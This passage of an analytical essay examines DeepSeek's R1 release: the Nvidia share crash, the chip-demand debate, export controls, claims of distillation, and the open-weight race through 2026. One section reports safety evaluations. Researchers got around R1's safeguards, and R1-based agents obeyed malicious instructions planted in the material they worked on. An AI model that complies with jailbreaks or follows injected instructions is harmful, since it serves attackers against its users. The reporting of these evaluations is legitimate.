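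Networking matters most in DeepSeek's case. V3's sub-networks sat on different chips, so the chips constantly had to send each other data. InfiniBand, the network between servers, carried 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. Epoch calculated that at this speed, sending the data to the sub-networks would have taken more than 11 days in one direction alone. With the return journey and the rest of the training calculations, the transfers could have taken longer than the actual 55-day run.

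DeepSeek worked around this by sending data while the chips were calculating. It also arranged the sub-networks so that more of the traffic went over NVLink, the faster connection inside each server. Nvidia sells both InfiniBand and NVLink, and DeepSeek saved money by using Nvidia's equipment unusually well. Delaney's explanation of why Nvidia is hard to replace also counts against his conclusion that Nvidia was finished.

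Nvidia was more vulnerable to competition in inference, the running of finished models, than in training. According to Nusca's newsletter, AMD and Groq had an advantage in inference, and Google and Amazon were designing chips for it. If R1 shifted spending from training to inference, Nvidia could sell more chips and still lose market share.

### What the market did on 27 January

Nvidia's shares were already down 12% before trading opened, according to TechPowerUp, so Delaney's forecast of a "bloodbath today" was a safe one. They closed 17% lower, at $118.42. The Star's *Nasdaq ends higher, tech shares recover from sell-off* (2025) reported that the fall wiped out about $593 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

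Other chip companies fell with Nvidia. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 9.2%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Nusca gave losses of over 19% for Broadcom, more than 15% for the US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and nearly 8% for ASML, which supplies TSMC. These may be intraday figures, in which case the closing losses would have been smaller. The worst performer in the S&P 500 was Vistra, a power producer whose shares had soared on hopes of supplying AI data centres. It fell 28.3%, as Choe reported for the Associated Press.

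Investors showed little sign of panic beyond AI. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 3.1%, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). Choe counted 351 S&P 500 companies whose shares rose. A version of the index that gives every company equal weight gained 0.1%.

Delaney says the market lost "nearly a trillion dollars", with Nvidia the biggest loser. That figure is about right for the whole market. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that Morningstar's broad index of US shares fell 1.45%. US shares were then worth roughly $60 trillion, so the loss was about $870 billion. Nvidia's loss was equal to about two-thirds of that.

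Nvidia rose $10.44 to $128.86 the following day, according to Briefing.com's next *Stock Market Update*. The shares had regained a little over two-fifths of their fall by the time most people could have watched Delaney's video and sold.

### The Jevons reply

Many of Nvidia's defenders that week appealed to the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more things. Nusca's newsletter applied the idea to AI. Large organisations had been slow to adopt it partly because of the running costs, so cheaper models might increase their use of it enough to raise total demand for chips.

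Whether this happens depends on how much demand grows in response, and it may not grow enough. Suppose a task that used to need ten GPU hours now needs one. If customers run five times as many tasks as before, they need half as many GPU hours. If they run 20 times as many, they need twice as many.

On the day of the crash, Fortune (2025) gave the opposing argument that companies might look for cheaper systems and rethink their reliance on high-performance chips. Big technology companies had also told investors that more spending would produce better AI, and V3 made that claim harder to defend. An investor could reasonably have expected demand to keep growing and still sold Nvidia, because its share price already assumed very rapid growth.

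Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered on 21 February, he said investors had wrongly pictured AI as one big training run followed by cheap use. He had an obvious interest in the matter, since the crash had cut his fortune by $20.8 billion, but he was right that reasoning models need a lot of computing after the initial training. Patel and colleagues, who had no such stake in Nvidia's share price, called the Jevons paradox overhyped but closer to the truth than the idea of a chip glut. They said DeepSeek's models were already affecting H100 and H200 prices.

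### Chip demand through late 2026

Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses by the time of Huang's interview. The company was worth about $2.9 trillion after the crash. In August 2026, it was worth more than $5.4 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026).

Sales grew even faster. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, up 110% from a year earlier. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

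So R1 did not burst the bubble. The sales figures are weaker evidence for the Jevons reply, because AI also became far more capable in those two years, and customers may have bought chips more for that reason than because each task had become cheaper. The figures also don't rule out a bubble that has yet to burst. In August 2026, when Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year, many analysts were still looking for signs that spending was about to peak.

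Nvidia's share price has remained a poor guide to how many chips it sells. In November 2026, the shares tumbled when Huang resigned, according to ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). They then fell about 13% after record quarterly results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), which also mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. On 23 November, Nvidia had the largest one-day gain in market value in stock market history, according to the German article *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026).

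## The race with China and the charge of copying

In his two January videos, Delaney treats R1 as a Chinese win over American companies, and he plainly enjoys it. He does not mention the US export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, or what criminals might do with a powerful model that anyone can download. Both subjects soon became central to the argument about DeepSeek in Washington.

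### A gift and a Sputnik moment

The Code Report of 21 January calls R1 a "gift" from China to the world in return for the lifting of America's TikTok ban. It says Altman was at Trump's inauguration when R1 arrived, and it includes a crude joke about the event involving Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. GoTranscript's transcript of the 27 January video says DeepSeek has walked right over OpenAI's "moat", a business term for an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The video also mentions a solemn post by Altman about revolutions and someone with an anime profile picture who told him to release a better model.

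DeepSeek is a private company, so saying that China released R1 is like saying that America released ChatGPT. Delaney quotes an American admirer of R1, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called it "a profound gift to the world".

Delaney reports that people were calling R1 a Sputnik moment, after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and says America needed more than a decade to make a comeback. The US had its own satellite in orbit within four months, and the decade was the time it took to reach the moon. R1 was also unusual in that Americans could have it too, which the comparison leaves out. Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to cloud customers within days.

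Trump reacted fairly calmly to DeepSeek's release. In remarks transcribed in GoTranscript's *Revoking AI Regulations to Boost Tech Innovation* (2025), he called it a "wake-up call" for American industry and praised his own repeal of Joe Biden's AI rules.

### Amodei's case for export controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, found the same events much less shocking. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, he argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what anyone following the field should have expected.

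Like Patel and colleagues, Amodei assumes that costs fall about fourfold a year. V3 came out nearly a year after the American models it resembled were trained, so an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thinks V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which accounts for a further factor of about two in training cost. Together, these mean V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $40 million, V3 should have cost about $5 million, close to the figure DeepSeek gave.

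He considered R1 less interesting than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could briefly keep up. He expected this to end quickly as the leading labs raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Amodei then argues that companies put any savings from efficiency into training better models, so efficiency doesn't reduce the number of chips they want. He expects that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China can't get the chips, he argues, only the US and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while, and they might keep their lead because AI can help build better AI. If China can get the chips, he fears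 it will put more of its talent and money into military uses.

Amodei thinks DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the export controls failed. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of three kinds. The US had allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023 and still allowed the H20, which Amodei wanted to ban. Any H100s must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei writes that it's possible to hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth.

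The argument about costs is the strongest part of the essay. The political argument depends on the US using an unchallenged lead well, which Amodei mostly assumes. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his position as preferring all-powerful American-owned AI to Chinese-owned AI. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if Chinese companies had fewer chips. None of this makes Amodei wrong about how many chips advanced AI needs. Viewers who had seen only Delaney's videos wouldn't have known there was a dispute.

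### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of Western ones. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though he gave no details, according to Fortune.

The most specific allegation came from a Bloomberg report, which *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models* (2025) summarises. OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated and blocked some accounts in August 2024 for suspected breaches of OpenAI's terms, and now believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. Neither company would describe its evidence. Delaney covered the accusation in "DeepSeek stole our tech... says OpenAI". The machine-written summary *DeepSeek stole our tech... says OpenAI* lists the lack of concrete evidence among his topics, and if that is accurate, he was right to raise it.

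The dates weaken the claim that copying explains R1. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, so accounts blocked in August can't have collected its answers. Even later accounts couldn't have seen o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it. R1-Zero learned to reason from problems whose answers a program could check, which doesn't require anyone else's model.

Copied answers could still have helped DeepSeek train R1's base model, V3. Some of V3's replies to users identified the model as ChatGPT. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but says it didn't add such material deliberately. By 2024, the web was full of text generated by ChatGPT, so those replies are consistent with both accidental and deliberate copying.

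OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models. If DeepSeek did so, it broke those terms, but "stole" suggests something more serious than a breach of contract. Many people also found it hard to sympathise with OpenAI, which had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking. The New York Times was already suing it over this. 404 Media made the point in its headline, "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers to build a competing model.

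OpenAI renewed the accusation in February 2026 in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. It said DeepSeek was still distilling its models and those of other American developers, according to Chinascope's *China Times*, a summary of a Taiwanese newspaper report. OpenAI also said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, including through third parties.

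Later that month, Anthropic published figures. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total. That is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1 a year earlier. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that so few exchanges could hardly have made much difference to DeepSeek's models, and that distillation explains less of China's progress than the American companies suggest.

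Lambert is probably right about DeepSeek, though the number of exchanges can understate their value. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and a good grader can be more useful than many ordinary examples. The figures for MiniMax and Moonshot are much larger and harder to dismiss, but they come from a competitor that wants tighter chip controls, and they concern events long after DeepSeek made R1.

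In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Kyle Chan argues that distillation is not the main explanation for China's progress. He says that by July 2026 the gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best American models was too narrow for copying alone to explain, and points to the talent and money China has put into AI. He still considers distillation an important problem and wants the US government to help the labs deal with it. A company can use Claude's answers to save time and still need very good engineers to build a model nearly as capable as Claude.

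### OpenAI's reply

Altman responded to R1 by bringing some releases forward, as the YouTube channel AI Explained noted in *o3-mini and the "AI War"*. The first was o3-mini, on 31 January 2025. Four days earlier, Delaney had told viewers that OpenAI would offer "O1 mini" to free users. This must be a slip or a transcription error for o3-mini, which Altman had just promised free users. According to CoinGeek, free users first got access to OpenAI's reasoning models with o3-mini, so they can't already have had o1-mini.

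Delaney's last video in the run covers o3-mini and Deep Research, which was at first available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. The summary *OpenAI o3 tries to curb stomp DeepSeek* says DeepSeek faced criticism for releasing a feature with the same name and function as someone else's. Delaney was more likely talking about OpenAI, because Google had launched a research tool called Deep Research in December 2024. If so, he was pointing out that OpenAI had borrowed an idea within days of complaining about DeepSeek.

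In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different approach to open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the company's top priority. His comments were much more cautious than the summary's account, in which he discussed a strategy of "open-sourcing everything." OpenAI did release the open-weight gpt-oss that August.

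In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead "is narrowing" and proposed banning Chinese models, as AI Explained's documentary *OpenAI is Not God* recounts. Delaney's cynicism about the company's motives looks reasonable here, because a ban would have removed a competitor that charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price.

### Bans on the app, and tests of the model

Several governments had restricted DeepSeek by the time of the o3-mini video, and Italy had gone furthest. Its privacy regulator gave the company 20 days to answer questions about personal data. DeepSeek replied in two days, saying it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. The regulator called this "completely insufficient" and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance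 in the dust* (2025).

Most of the other bans covered only government work. Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek, and Australia barred it from official devices. The US Navy told its members not to use it, and Texas introduced restrictions. The Pentagon began blocking it after employees connected to its Chinese servers, according to a TechCrunch headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2025).

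Delaney's video also covered a senator's proposal to punish the use of DeepSeek with up to 20 years in prison. The proposal was Josh Hawley's bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and the 20 years came from the maximum penalty in existing export law. Some critics feared that downloading a model would count as importing it, but the bill didn't single out DeepSeek's users.

These measures mostly deal with data going to China. Running R1 at home avoids that problem but doesn't prevent misuse. The Hoover list also includes a Wired story from 31 January about safety tests that R1 had failed. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated method to get around R1's safeguards and succeeded with all 50 of their harmful requests. Weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models, as the researchers also succeeded with 96% of requests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26% on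 an early version of o1.

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about bioweapons. He didn't think R1 was dangerous yet, but he worried that later models would be.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. An updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese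 Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to put down to bias, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls and was keen to promote American AI.

The censorship in R1 went beyond Delaney's joke about Tiananmen. Because R1's weights were public, the search company Perplexity could retrain it to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity released the retrained model in February 2025. Anyone with similar skills can remove an open-weight model's safeguards in the same way, and the developer can't take the weights back.

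Some developers now try to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models' training data. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far more capable at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

### The gap in late 2026

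R1 encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their weights. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, and Chinese engineers and executives often credited DeepSeek's example. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, as Scientific American reported. By then, some Chinese companies had started to keep their models closed.

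DeepSeek didn't join them. It released V4 in April 2026 under the same MIT licence as R1. Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4* that the larger version takes up 865 gigabytes and has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. In its own paper, DeepSeek put V4 "3 to 6 months behind" the best models. ChinaTalk wrote in its own *DeepSeek V4* that the gap felt wider.

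Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came closer in July. It ranked third on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text and led in front-end coding on Arena, the voting site from the Llama 4 affair. Arena's votes reflect style as well as ability, so the Artificial Analysis ranking is the better guide to ability.

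Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, compared K3's effect on investors to R1's. But the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by The AI Daily Brief, said K3 was not "a Sputnik moment demanding panic". He thought it marked the end of a period in which having the most capable model was enough for a lasting advantage.

Usage figures partly support him. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Businesses can give routine work to cheap models and save expensive ones for hard problems. But OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate China's share of the whole market.

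Chinese models are also no longer always cheaper. K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison pointed out that this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In January 2025, o1 cost 27 times as much as R1.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?". The best American models were still some months ahead. Delaney's claim that open models had caught up was nearly true of R1 and o1 in January 2025, but the leading labs have stayed ahead since. Amodei made the opposite mistake when he expected that soon only a few companies would be able to make good reasoning models, since several Chinese companies now make them.

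Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw K3 as evidence of the limits of American chip controls. The controls had a large gap because Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects that losing this overseas access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.
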